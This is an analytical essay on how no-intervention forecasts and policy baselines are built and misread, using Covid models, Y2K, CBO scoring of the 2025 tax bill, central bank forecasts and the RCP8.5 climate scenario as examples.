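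In late March 2020, after the lockdown had begun, Ferguson said that British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. Truth or Fiction (2020) describes how people took this as a retreat from his earlier figure of half a million, although that figure assumed no intervention and the new one assumed the lockdown. Critics attacked the higher figure, which nobody could test directly because Britain had intervened. The forecast that people could test was the lower one, and it was less than half the actual number of deaths. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* reports 45,130 deaths in England alone by 1 June.

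The same study estimates that England would have had about 12,000 deaths by then if measures had started a week earlier, and about 3,100 if they had started two weeks earlier. So a two-week error about the stage of the epidemic could easily explain the miss. But the estimate assumes that people would have complied just as well when fewer were dying.

None of Report 9's scenarios matches what Britain did, so comparing its suppression figure with the outcome can't show how accurate it was. Its strictest policy resembled the measures announced from 16 to 20 March more than the full lockdown of 23 March, and Britain began suppression at a later stage of the epidemic than any scenario assumed. A fairer test is to rerun the model with the real policies and dates. Ken Rice and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh did this in the *BMJ* in 2020. They found that the model would have forecast the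 later data well if it had started with a reproduction number of about 3.5, instead of the 2.0 to 2.6 that Report 9 used. The reproduction number here is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. The rerun is reassuring about the model's structure, but a suitable reproduction number was much easier to choose after the deaths were known than in March.

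### Bad assumptions and bad models

A projection can be wrong because events differed from the scenario's assumptions or because the model was poor. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, developed a way to distinguish these two causes. The hub combined projections from several teams, usually for four scenarios at a time, which might pair high or low vaccine uptake with a more or less infectious variant.

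The evaluation went roughly as follows:

1. Discard every week after an unforeseen variant became dominant, since no scenario described that world. This removed 79 of 400 projection weeks.
2. For the remaining weeks, compare each scenario's assumptions with what happened to vaccination and the virus, and keep the closest scenario or scenarios.
3. Score the projections only for those weeks and scenarios, which were 31% of the total.

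If the models had been well calibrated, their 95% intervals would have contained the true number of deaths 95% of the time. Even when the assumptions were nearly right, the combined projection's intervals contained it only 78% of the time, and the typical individual model's about 42%, so the teams were overconfident.

This is probably the fairest scoring method available, but it can't be used to score a warning that succeeded, because the "nobody acts" scenario is the first to be excluded when somebody acts. That scenario's credibility then depends on how well the same model did in scenarios closer to reality, and a model that did well there might still be wrong about a world where hospitals overflow and people are frightened. Howerton and colleagues also couldn't assess the hub's assumptions about distancing and similar measures, which are the assumptions that matter most here.

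Estimates of lives saved have the same weakness. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) reports an Imperial estimate that measures had saved 3.1 million lives in 11 countries by 4 May 2020, 470,000 of them in Britain. Adding Britain's actual deaths to the British figure gives about the same total as Report 9, but this hardly confirms the forecast independently. The model attributed the fall in transmission to government measures and compared the result with a world where nobody changed their behaviour. The analysis of 13 European countries mentioned earlier attributes about two-fifths of the combined effect to voluntary changes.

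### Places that did less

Sweden's experience of COVID-19 is good evidence about whether restrictions have to be compulsory, but much weaker evidence about what happens when people carry on as normal. Its government relied mostly on recommendations rather than a lockdown, and the country suffered nothing close to an unmitigated epidemic. But Swedes reduced their contacts almost as much as people in many other European countries, and the government did ban gatherings of more than 50 people and move older pupils to remote teaching. Mishra, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19*, therefore asked what would have happened if each country had adopted the others' policies.

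Bulgaria came closer to the unmitigated epidemic in Report 9. It locked down early in spring 2020, had largely lifted its measures by autumn, and did not bring them back to any great extent. Excess deaths in November and December were about 0.25% of the population, and a second wave the next spring killed another 0.2%. Report 9 projected that about 0.8% of the British population would die without intervention. Bulgaria shows that deaths on something like that scale were possible in Europe, and that people's own caution does not always prevent them. It can't show that Britain would have had 510,000 deaths, because Bulgaria has an older population and different hospitals, and its second wave came from a more infectious variant.

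These comparisons come from Ferguson, who was defending his own work and had reason to choose Bulgaria. But including people's voluntary reactions in a forecast doesn't automatically make it less alarming, as his critics might expect. In March 2020 Steven Riley, a colleague at Imperial, wrote a paper in which frightened people partly suppressed the epidemic by themselves. The paper still projected between 400,000 and 1.7 million deaths, because the epidemic lasted up to 18 months and the virus killed four to five times as many of those infected once hospitals were full. Ferguson doubted that fear would prolong an epidemic so much, and thinks later events bore this out.

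### The year 2000 problem and the ozone layer

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900. Forecasts of what would happen if nobody repaired them ranged from wrong invoices to failing power grids. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong.

The Y2K warnings can be judged partly by looking at the many places that did less to prepare. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that countries such as Italy, which had spent far less than the United States, had no more trouble, and neither did the many small American firms that had repaired nothing. He also pointed out that many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and their software handled dates in 2000 without serious failures.

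This is fairly strong evidence that much of the spending was unnecessary, and that waiting to fix what broke would have been cheaper for many systems. It is weaker evidence about banks and power companies, because nearly all of them repaired their systems. Places that did little also benefited from others' work, because software suppliers sold the corrected versions everywhere. Some errors were also less visible than a power cut. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for months, so more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. The warning was probably right about some systems and wrong about most, so a single verdict on Y2K would be misleading.

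Every country shares the ozone layer, so warnings about it can't be judged by comparing countries that acted with countries that didn't. The evidence comes from simulations instead. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated the "world avoided" by the Montreal Protocol, in which production of ozone-destroying chemicals was never regulated and grew by 3% a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost 67% of its ozone compared with 1980, and sunburning radiation in northern summers had more than doubled.

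The chemistry behind this is much easier to trust than a model of human behaviour, because scientists can test it in laboratories and against the Antarctic ozone hole, and forecasts don't change how ozone molecules react. The assumed 3% growth is more doubtful. Without a treaty, some countries would probably have passed their own laws, and companies might have found substitutes anyway. American consumers had started to abandon aerosol sprays in the 1970s, before their government banned most uses of the chemicals in them. The simulation supports the claim that unchecked growth would have been disastrous, but how much of the difference to credit to the treaty depends on what people would have done without it.

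### Did the warning cause the response?

Suppose the danger was real and the response averted it. The warning might still have made no difference, if people would have acted anyway.

*Ebola in West Africa*, an account of CDC's role in the epidemic, calls the agency's model "key to increasing the speed and scale" of the American and global response. But Liberia's weekly cases peaked about a week before CDC released its projection, so the projection can't have caused cases to start falling there. The US government had also promised help before the release. The warning could still have sped up what came later, including in Sierra Leone, where weekly cases did not peak until November.

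News reports likewise credited Report 9 with toughening British policy. But Ferguson says the government had in effect decided on suppression the day before the report came out, and that many other European countries had decided earlier. His team had been sharing results privately with officials, and he believes ministers saw its slides on 15 March. So the modelling may well have influenced the decision even though its publication did not. Testing this would require knowing what ministers planned to do before they saw the slides.

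## What should an official baseline assume about policies not yet adopted?

Governments also have to project what would happen without a new law to estimate what it would cost or achieve. This projection is called a baseline, and someone has to decide whether it includes measures that have not passed but probably will.

### Present law, with exceptions

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that serves the US Congress, projects federal spending, revenue and deficits ten years ahead. CBO assumes that current tax and spending laws generally stay in place, largely because statutes require it to. The projections are a benchmark for measuring the effects of proposed laws and "are not predictions of budgetary or economic outcomes," according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office*.

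This suits an agency that works for both parties, since it never has to publish a guess about which bills will pass. It also keeps a bill's effects out of the baseline that Congress uses to judge the bill. But the baseline can be a poor forecast even when everybody knows what Congress is likely to do. In January 2025, CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* projected that revenue would rise from 17.1% of GDP in 2025 to 18.2% by 2027, partly because provisions of the 2017 tax act were due to expire. Concord Coalition's *Understanding the CBO Baseline* points out that CBO had to assume they would expire, although Congress would most likely extend the tax cuts. If Congress did nothing, taxes would rise and the deficit would be smaller, so the no-intervention forecast was the reassuring one, unlike in the Ebola and Covid cases.

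The baseline departs from present law in some ways. Congress approves many agencies' budgets a year at a time, so they would soon run out of money if it passed nothing. The baseline assumes that this funding continues, and the version of the rules in *2 USC 907* adjusts it for inflation. According to a CBO presentation (2021), the baseline must also assume full funding for entitlements such as Social Security, even if a programme's trust fund is due to run out. Spending programmes that began before the Balanced Budget Act of 1997 and cost more than $50 million a year are also assumed to continue past their expiry dates, while most expiring tax cuts are assumed to lapse.

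The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget (CRFB), which campaigns for lower deficits, defends departures of this kind. CRFB's *Separating "Current Law" from A "Do Nothing" Baseline* explains that lawmakers changed the assumptions to get a useful benchmark. But it is hard to tell from the phrase "current law" how much they changed. Representative Cline asked CBO to list and quantify every deviation, in questions the agency published with its answers (CBO, 2026).

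### One bill, two scores

The difference in treatment between taxes and spending became a political issue in 2025, when Republicans wanted to extend the 2017 tax cuts. CBO estimated the Senate bill's effect on deficits against two baselines. The January baseline assumed that the tax cuts would expire on schedule, and CBO estimated that the bill would add nearly $3.3 trillion to deficits through 2034 relative to it (Bloomberg Government, *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says*, 2025). The other baseline, requested by the chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, assumed that 26 provisions of the 2017 act would continue. Relative to that baseline, CBO (2025) estimated that the same bill would reduce deficits by $507.6 billion.

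Both scores can be correct, because they compare the bill with different futures:

| What Congress does | Deficits through 2034, compared with letting the tax cuts expire |
|---|---|
| Lets the tax cuts expire | no change |
| Extends the 26 provisions and does nothing else | about $3.8 trillion higher |
| Passes the Senate bill | about $3.3 trillion higher |

The current-law score measures the bill against expiry, and the "current policy" score measures it against extension. The projected deficit if the bill passes is the same in both.

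The choice of baseline affected whether the finance committee's part of the bill, Title VII, stayed within the Senate's deficit limits. The bill was on a fast track that needs only a simple majority, but the budget resolution let Title VII add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over the decade, and Senate rules restrict additions after that. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the budget committee, asked CBO whether Title VII would exceed either limit. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025) found that it would exceed both when measured against the January baseline, adding nearly $3.5 trillion. Measured against the chairman's baseline, it reduced deficits by $0.3 trillion and did not increase them after 2034.

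Supporters of the current-policy baseline fairly complained that the rules treat large, old spending programmes more generously than tax cuts. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, exaggerated when he objected to assuming that "spending will continue into eternity, but current law tax levels will not", as quoted in Townhall's *OMB Director Projects Budget Bill Will Cut Deficit by $1.4T*, since the rules don't assume that all spending continues. The current-policy baseline was probably also the better forecast of what would happen if this bill failed, because Congress would likely have passed some other extension.

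But Congress was deciding whether to extend these provisions. In 2017 it had set them to expire, so the estimates for that law included little of their cost in later years. If the 2025 baseline assumes that they continue, the estimate for the 2025 law also leaves out the cost of extending them, and about $3.8 trillion is not counted in the estimate for any law. Congress could do the same with any temporary policy. For example, it could enact a tax cut costing $100 billion a year for one year, count $100 billion, and then make it permanent at no apparent cost.

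Scoring against current law also has a weakness, because it rewards lawmakers for giving their policies early expiry dates. CBO estimated that making ten temporary provisions of the enacted law permanent would add another $858 billion, according to American Action Forum's *CBO Estimates the Fiscal Impact of the One Big Beautiful Bill*. Under this method, though, the cost still appears if a later Congress extends them. Vought's complaint is a good argument for treating expiring taxes and expiring spending alike, but it doesn't justify leaving the cost of an extension out of the estimate that Congress uses to vote on it.

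The disagreement continued after the bill became law. Zaretsky, in *DailyDeduction New CBO Estimates, Proposed IRS Allocation, And School Choice*, reports CBO's final estimate that it would add $3.4 trillion to deficits relative to current law. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has to keep a running tally of what new laws cost, and a tally in deficit can trigger automatic spending cuts. OMB's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) records the law as saving $1.4 trillion through 2035, which the administration calls its "true budgetary impact". The same report, using the baseline that the statute requires, puts the cost of all that session's laws at $4.4 trillion. The tally triggered no automatic cuts because Congress had already passed another law resetting it to zero.

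### Central banks and their own future decisions

A central bank's inflation forecast depends heavily on the interest rates the bank itself will set. Central banks have used three assumptions about those rates, and each gives the forecast a different meaning.

The simplest assumption for a central bank's forecast is that interest rates stay where they are. The forecast is then a no-intervention forecast, and if it shows inflation well above target, the bank probably needs to raise rates. The European Central Bank used this assumption until 2006. It becomes awkward over longer periods because mortgage rates and exchange rates already reflect what traders expect the bank to do. A forecast that combines them with an unchanged policy rate assumes that traders are wrong and never correct their expectations.

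Alternatively, the bank can assume that rates follow the path financial markets expect. If inflation then misses the target, either the bank will have to surprise the markets or the markets will have to change their minds. The Bank of England published forecasts on both assumptions in November 2022, when its policy rate was 3% and markets expected a peak of about 5.25%:

| Assumed interest rates | Inflation in two years | Inflation in three years |
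|---|---|---|
| They stay at 3% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| They follow the path markets expect | 1.4% | 0.0% |

The Bank's target is 2%, so the second row implied that markets expected rates to rise too far. The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said so that day. The Bank published the 0.0% figure partly to explain why it didn't expect to follow that path, so anyone who took it as the Bank's prediction would have missed this. Rates eventually reached 5.25% in August 2023, after inflation proved more persistent than the Bank had forecast.

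This assumption also creates a feedback loop like those described earlier. Traders read the forecast and change their expectations, and the next forecast uses those expectations as an input.

The remaining option is for the bank to publish the interest-rate path it plans to follow. New Zealand's central bank has done this since 1997, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, credits it with pioneering conditional policy paths. Norway's and Sweden's central banks adopted the practice in the following decade. This option comes closest to an all-things-considered forecast. But a bank that plans to meet its target will nearly always forecast that inflation returns to target, so readers can learn little from the inflation figure about whether rates need to change. A reader who sees 2% and concludes that rates don't need to rise makes the same mistake as the legislator who sees a 10% risk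 and decides that the law is unimportant. The interest-rate path contains the useful information, though people may mistake it for a promise.

### New regulations

Agencies that write regulations have more discretion than CBO. In the United States they follow OMB's Circular A-4, which explains how to estimate a rule's costs and benefits. OMB replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. Cordes (2026), who peer-reviewed the replacement, recounts that the Trump administration rescinded it in January 2025. The administration reinstated the 2003 version, which is now in force.

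Under the 2003 circular, the baseline should be the agency's best assessment of how the world would look without the proposed rule. That can include market trends, how well companies comply with existing rules, and changes in regulation by the agency or others. So the baseline may include a rule that another agency is expected to adopt, but the circular doesn't specify how likely its adoption must be. Where more than one baseline is reasonable and the choice makes a large difference, the circular recommends presenting results against several.

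The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) calls its baseline a "no-policy-change" scenario. The name is misleading because the scenario includes policies that officials expect to be in operation by the time the policy being assessed takes effect. It can also include the Commission's own proposals before the European Parliament and national governments have adopted them. If those lawmakers are clearly going to change a proposal substantially, the baseline should reflect the version they are expected to pass.

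The baseline also changes over time, even without the new policy. The toolbox gives the example of a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If people drive as much as before, emissions fall by about 10%. If they drive 20% more, emissions end up 8% higher than today, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Without the rule they would have been 20% higher than today, so a comparison with today's emissions would wrongly suggest that the rule had failed.

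For policies with an expiry date, the Commission lets officials decide whether the baseline should assume the policy continues, based on how effective it has been and how committed politicians are to continuing it. If officials assume it continues, they should usually also analyse repealing it, to show the effect of letting it end. Congress could have done this for the 2017 tax cuts by pairing a baseline in which they continued with an estimate that ending them would save about $3.8 trillion.

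Both sets of guidelines also cover rules that an agency is obliged to adopt. A pure forecast would treat the adoption of such a rule as nearly certain, so the rule's measured benefit would be close to zero however much good it did. The Commission therefore compares options against a "no action" scenario when the law requires it to act. Similarly, when a rule mostly restates what a statute requires, Circular A-4 directs agencies to compare it with the world before the statute.

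### Which number for which decision

Adding costs to the earlier example shows what happens when someone uses the wrong baseline. The law in that example was 80% likely to pass and would cut the risk of harm from 30% to 5%, so the all-things-considered forecast was 10%. Suppose the harm would cost $100 billion and the law would cost $10 billion.

The law cuts the risk by 25 percentage points, which is worth $25 billion on average and easily justifies the law's cost. An official who assumed the risk was 10% without the law would value the law at only $5 billion and recommend rejecting it.

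An analyst who knows that the law cuts the risk by five-sixths might instead apply that reduction to the published 10% and get 1.7%, a third of the true 5%. This counts the law's effect twice, because the 10% already includes a 20-point reduction from the 80% chance of a 25-point effect. The mistake makes the law look less useful, since it appears to remove about 8 points instead of 25. It also makes the risk that remains under the law look smaller than it is, so anyone planning for that risk will prepare too little.

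The analyst can undo the forecaster's assumption if the forecaster has published the 80%. If x is the risk without the law, then

0.10 = x × (1 − 0.8 × 5/6) = x / 3

so x is 30%. A forecaster who includes expected policies should therefore say how likely each one is.

The 30% figure can mislead people too. An insurer setting money aside before the vote should expect an average loss of $10 billion, but it would reserve $30 billion if it used 30% as its forecast. Or suppose a city is considering a precaution that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 20%. If the city has to decide before the vote, it should use the 10% figure and skip the precaution. If it can wait, it should take the precaution only if the law fails.

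Leaving an expected law out of the baseline can also make other policies look too good. Suppose a regulator is considering a separate measure that would halve the remaining risk. If the baseline is the 30% risk without the law, the measure removes 15 percentage points. But the law will probably pass, which lowers the expected risk to 10% and the measure's expected effect to 5 points. If the measure costs $10 billion, the regulator might adopt it based on the first estimate but reject it based on the second.

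So 10% is the wrong baseline for legislators deciding on the law, but the right one for a regulator who has no influence over it. A sensible rule is to leave the decision under appraisal out of the baseline and include what others might do, weighted by how likely they are to do it. The rule is harder to apply when the same body makes both decisions, as Congress did with its tax cuts, or when one decision affects the other.

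### Two rules against the same danger

Separate appraisals can also go wrong when two policies overlap. Suppose one agency proposes licensing and another proposes inspections, both to prevent the same harm:

| Rules in force | Risk of harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 30% |
| Licensing only | 10% |
| Inspections only | 10% |
| Both | 5% |

If each agency compares its own rule with current law, each can truthfully report that its rule removes 20 points. These figures add up to 40 points, but the two rules together remove only 25 of the original 30. The figures overlap because inspections would also prevent most of the disasters that licensing would prevent.

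Appraising the rules in the order of their adoption makes their separate effects add up to the correct total. If licensing comes first, it removes 20 points and inspections remove the remaining 5. If inspections come first, the figures are reversed. But whichever agency acts first gets four times as much credit for a rule that is no better than the other, so an agency that wants an impressive appraisal has a reason to hurry.

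The order also affects which rules are worth having. Suppose again that the harm would cost $100 billion and each rule costs $10 billion. Either rule alone has a net benefit of $10 billion. Adding the other costs another $10 billion but prevents only $5 billion of expected harm, so the best policy is to adopt only one. If both agencies measure against current law, both rules look worthwhile and the government adopts both, which halves the net benefit to $5 billion. If each agency includes the other's proposal in its baseline, each finds that its own rule lowers the risk by only 5 percentage points and isn't worth the cost. Both may then withdraw their proposals, leaving the risk at 30%.

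The Commission's guidelines help prevent this. They require the same baseline for all proposals in a package and suggest alternative baselines to show the effects of related proposals. But a shared baseline that includes none of the proposals still produces the 40 points unless somebody also estimates their combined effect.

An agency that can't wait for the other's decision can weight the two cases by their probability. If licensing is 80% likely, inspections reduce the risk by an expected 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points, slightly too little to justify a cost of $10 billion. This assumes that adopting inspections won't change the chance of licensing. If the other agency would drop its licensing plan in response, the risk is 14% without inspections (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 30%) and 10% with them, a reduction of only 4 points.

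Forecasters could report overlaps as CBO did for the 2025 bill, when it estimated each title separately and added a line for interactions among them. CRFB's *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt* lists those interactions at about $3 billion. For the two rules, the equivalent would be 20 points for licensing, 20 for inspections and minus 15 for the overlap, for a total of 25. Publishing the full table of four risks is better still, because each agency can then see what its rule would add with or without the other.

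If an annual report needs a single figure for each rule, averaging over the two possible orders gives 12.5 points each, which add up to the correct total. But the government shouldn't use this average to choose rules. Each rule would appear to be worth $12.5 billion against a cost of $10 billion, so the government would again adopt both.

The same table applies in reverse to deregulation. Once both rules are in force, repealing either saves $10 billion and raises the risk by only 5 points, so repeal looks worthwhile. If two agencies each repealed their own rule on the assumption that the other's would stay, they would together save $20 billion but raise the expected cost of the harm by $25 billion.

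## What happened when a no-policy climate scenario was read as the expected future?

A statute sets out what a US budget baseline assumes, but readers of climate research often had only a label to go by. Hundreds of papers in the 2010s described RCP8.5, the high-emissions scenario mentioned earlier, as "business as usual". Many readers concluded that the world was heading there, although the scenario's designers had meant something much narrower.

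### How researchers build emissions scenarios

Emissions in 2100 depend on how many people there are, how rich they are and what fuels they burn. Researchers choose assumptions about each of these and put them into an integrated assessment model, which simulates the energy system and calculates emissions. Climate modellers then work out how those emissions would affect temperature, rainfall and other aspects of the climate. A full climate model takes so much computing time that modelling centres can run only a handful of scenarios to represent the thousands that researchers have published.

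The main scenario sets of the 1990s and 2000 left out climate policy on purpose. Hausfather (2019), in *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, explains that they covered futures in which population, growth and technology differ but governments make no concerted effort to cut emissions. Such futures are useful as benchmarks. Suppose a model projects emissions of 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without a carbon tax and 50 billion with one. If nothing else in the model has changed, the tax accounts for the difference of 30 billion tonnes.

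The next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), departed from this design because time was short. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, was due to report in 2013, and climate modellers needed inputs by 2010. Energy modellers couldn't finish new social and economic storylines by then, so they started with four levels of radiative forcing in 2100 and supplied one emissions path leading to each. Radiative forcing is the extra heat that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, and the 8.5 in RCP8.5 means 8.5 watts per square metre. The full storylines came out in 2017, about five years late.

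The four pathways came from different models with different assumptions about population, economies and technology, and only RCP8.5 came from a run without climate policy. The gap between RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 therefore reflects those differences as well as climate policy. Richard Moss and colleagues, who described the process in *Nature* in 2010, warned researchers against treating RCP8.5 as the no-policy baseline for the other three. Many did so anyway. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. writes in *How Climate Change Became Apocalyptic* that tens of thousands of papers treat RCP8.5 as the baseline and RCP4.5 or RCP2.6 as the result of successful policy.

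### Why the 90th percentile isn't a 10% chance

RCP8.5 was designed as a high scenario. Its forcing was at about the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios published at the time, and around 40 published scenarios reached a similar level. Its designers wrote that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the four pathways.

*High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (2024) points out that the 90th percentile does not imply a 10% chance of something worse, because modellers had not designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely. If a team had published ten more coal-heavy scenarios, RCP8.5 would have dropped to a lower percentile, even though the world would have been no more likely to burn the coal.

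People who tried to estimate the probability of RCP8.5 got very different answers. Hausfather's 2019 history mentions a survey in which energy experts gave it a 5% chance among possible no-policy futures, and a study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus that put the chance of exceeding it at 35%.

Detlef van Vuuren, who led the paper that introduced the RCPs, gives a reason to expect forcing below 8.5. Reaching 8.5 requires several conditions at once, such as fast population growth and heavy coal use. A level of 6 or 7 can result from moderate values for every factor, or from a high value for one and a low value for another, so many more possible futures reach that level.

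The hardest part of RCP8.5 to believe was its coal use, which grows at least five-fold by 2100, partly because people turn coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued in 2017 that the world might not have that much recoverable coal. But the idea looked less strange when the scenario came out in 2011. Global coal use had grown by nearly 50% over the previous ten years and carbon dioxide emissions by 30%, while cleaner energy was still expensive in most countries (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, in *Factcheck*).

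### How it became "business as usual"

Some of the confusion came from the phrase "business as usual". In the 2011 paper that set out the scenario, Keywan Riahi and colleagues called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario", meaning a high one among many business-as-usual scenarios. Other researchers shortened this to "business as usual". Riahi later told Hausfather that the paper should have been clearer.

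Pielke puts more of the blame on the IPCC. At an IPCC workshop in 2007, the no-policy scenarios ranged from about 20 to 100 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2100, and the pathways that became RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 marked the two ends of that range. The IPCC's 2013 and 2014 reports presented RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 as policy scenarios and started the no-policy range at about 50 billion tonnes. That left climate modellers with RCP8.5 as their only no-policy pathway. Pielke can't fully explain what happened to the lower scenarios, and doubts that anybody removed them to make climate change look worse.

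The label then spread to fields where few people knew this history. Two papers from 2020, *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, on coral reef experiments, and *How will air quality effects on human health, crops and ecosystems change*, call RCP8.5 business as usual. In 2021 Chris Field, a former co-chair of an IPCC working group, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, defended the description as "100% accurate" (quoted in Pielke 2026, *RCP8.5 Is Officially Dead*). They meant a fossil-fuelled path with no climate policies, and RCP8.5 is one such path. But most people also take "business as usual" to mean what will probably happen, and RCP8.5's designers had never presented it as the likely outcome.

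According to Pielke, governments widely adopted RCP8.5 for adaptation planning. One reader of his essay describes a project that used RCP8.5 to predict temperatures in Californian cities and recommended which trees to plant. A city choosing street trees has no influence over world emissions, so, like the regulator in the previous section, it should include what others will probably do in its forecast. A city designing a flood barrier has a better reason to consider a high scenario, because a barrier that is too low can cost far more than one that is too high, but it still helps to know that the scenario is a high one.

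### A match within 1%

In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters urged people to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". They argued that this scenario, RCP8.5, had become less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 the same year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Woodwell Climate, the research centre where Schwalm and Duffy worked, set out their case in an announcement titled *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk*. They argued that total emissions since 2005 had matched RCP8.5 to within 1%, and that it was also the best match up to mid-century under current and stated policies. This mattered because decisions mostly concern the next few decades. They added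 that using a lower pathway for the past 15 years "assumes a level of mitigation that did not occur".

The 1% is weaker evidence than it seems, because cumulative emissions diverge slowly. Suppose two scenarios start at the same level of emissions, which then grow by 2% a year in one and 1% a year in the other. After 15 years the totals differ by only 7%, and uncertainty about emissions from forest clearance and other land use could hide much of that. After 95 years they differ by 77%. A close match in 2020 is therefore a poor guide to 2100. Yearly emissions reveal a difference sooner, and McSweeney and colleagues report that over the past decade these have been closer to RCP4.5.

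The point about mitigation doesn't hold up either. Most published no-policy scenarios had lower emissions than RCP8.5, so emissions could fall below it without any mitigation.

The claim about mid-century mattered more to planners. Hausfather and Peters replied in the same journal that the IEA's projections for fossil-fuel emissions were well below RCP8.5, and that the apparent match depended on what Schwalm and colleagues had assumed about land use. Their argument seems stronger to me, because anyone planning for 2050 needs to know what power stations and cars will emit, and the IEA had modelled those emissions directly.

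Pielke and Justin Ritchie made a broader criticism in a 2021 paper on the misuse of climate scenarios. Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, summarises it by describing someone who asks for a weather forecast for a picnic and gets an excellent one for Mars. The climate models might be right about what RCP8.5's emissions would do, but that doesn't help if those emissions won't happen. Pielke also argues that the high baseline exaggerated both the costs and the benefits of cutting emissions, because a policy measured against it has to cut more emissions to reach a given target and prevents more damage by doing so.

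### The highest pathway goes

SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, reached the same forcing with about 20% more carbon dioxide by the end of the century and less of other gases. Of the five storylines published in 2017, only the one with very fast, fossil-fuelled growth could produce emissions that high.

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven scenarios for the next round of climate models in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* and dropped the no-policy scenario. They called emissions at that level "implausible", citing the cost of renewables, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Emissions in the new top scenario, called High, are far lower. When Hausfather ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model, High gave 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6°C to 4.9°C for the highest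 scenarios of the three previous generations.

The instruction to make High "as high as plausible" was evidently imprecise, since the scenario's total emissions fell before modellers got the final version. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) compares total fossil-fuel emissions up to 2100: 7,380 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in SSP5-8.5, 4,349 billion in the provisional version of High in April, and 3,438 billion in the final version in July.

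Van Vuuren and colleagues tried to prevent the old misreading. They write that the High scenario is "not a 'business-as-usual' scenario" or a no-policy reference for the others. It describes governments repealing climate policies, cooperating less and turning back to fossil fuels. The Medium scenario keeps the policies of 2025 and adds none, and they say that nobody should treat it as the most likely outcome.

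It gives no probabilities, because methods for estimating them rely on judgments that researchers don't widely share, but it says the scenarios at the edges are probably less likely than those in the middle. This is only slightly more guidance than users of RCP8.5 had, and people who need a probability will presumably supply their own, as those users did.

All seven scenarios also leave out the damage that climate change would do to economies and ecosystems, so that researchers who add the damage later don't count it twice. The omission matters most for High, in which the world warms by 3.3°C but the damage from that warming has no effect on emissions.

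Repealing every climate policy now would not recreate the conditions in RCP8.5. Solar panels would stay cheap, and Hausfather doubts that coal use would grow nearly as much as RCP8.5 assumed. The meaning of "no policy" has changed since 2011, when most of today's cheap technology didn't exist, because of 15 years of subsidies and falling costs.

### The argument of May 2026

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted that its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues point out that the committee, the IPCC, made no such admission. A separate international group designs the scenarios, and the IPCC reviews research that uses them. According to Pielke's history, the IPCC had a larger role in the older set, because it asked for new scenarios in 2006 and ran the workshop that recommended them. Trump also treated a scenario as a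 failed prediction, as critics did with the forecast of half a million Covid deaths in Britain.

Some of what the administration had said on the subject was right. An executive order of May 2025 noted that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome, and Hausfather and Peters had done so.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2026), in *Scenarios, schmenarios…*, called the hostile version of events "bad faith BS", since researchers update their scenarios for every new round of models. He is right that the update was routine, but that doesn't excuse the years of mislabelling, which people sympathetic to climate policy had also complained about. In *RCP 8.5 is officially bollox*, Michael Liebreich says he has warned the clean energy community since 2018 against basing the case for action on a wildly implausible scenario. The danger was that opponents would use the scenario's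 failure to dismiss the whole case, as Trump did in his post.

### Was it always unlikely, or did policy make it so?

Two conflicting explanations for the lower outlook soon appeared. In *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (2026), Andrew King, who co-authored the new scenarios, credits action to cut emissions. Pielke takes the opposite view in a post titled *No, RCP8.5 did not become implausible because of climate policy*.

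Van Vuuren and Chris Smith, who also helped write the new scenarios, gave McSweeney and colleagues accounts of RCP8.5 that differ but can both be right. Van Vuuren said it has "never been a likely outcome". Smith said it "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future". An outcome with a one in ten chance, for example, is unlikely but can still become much less likely.

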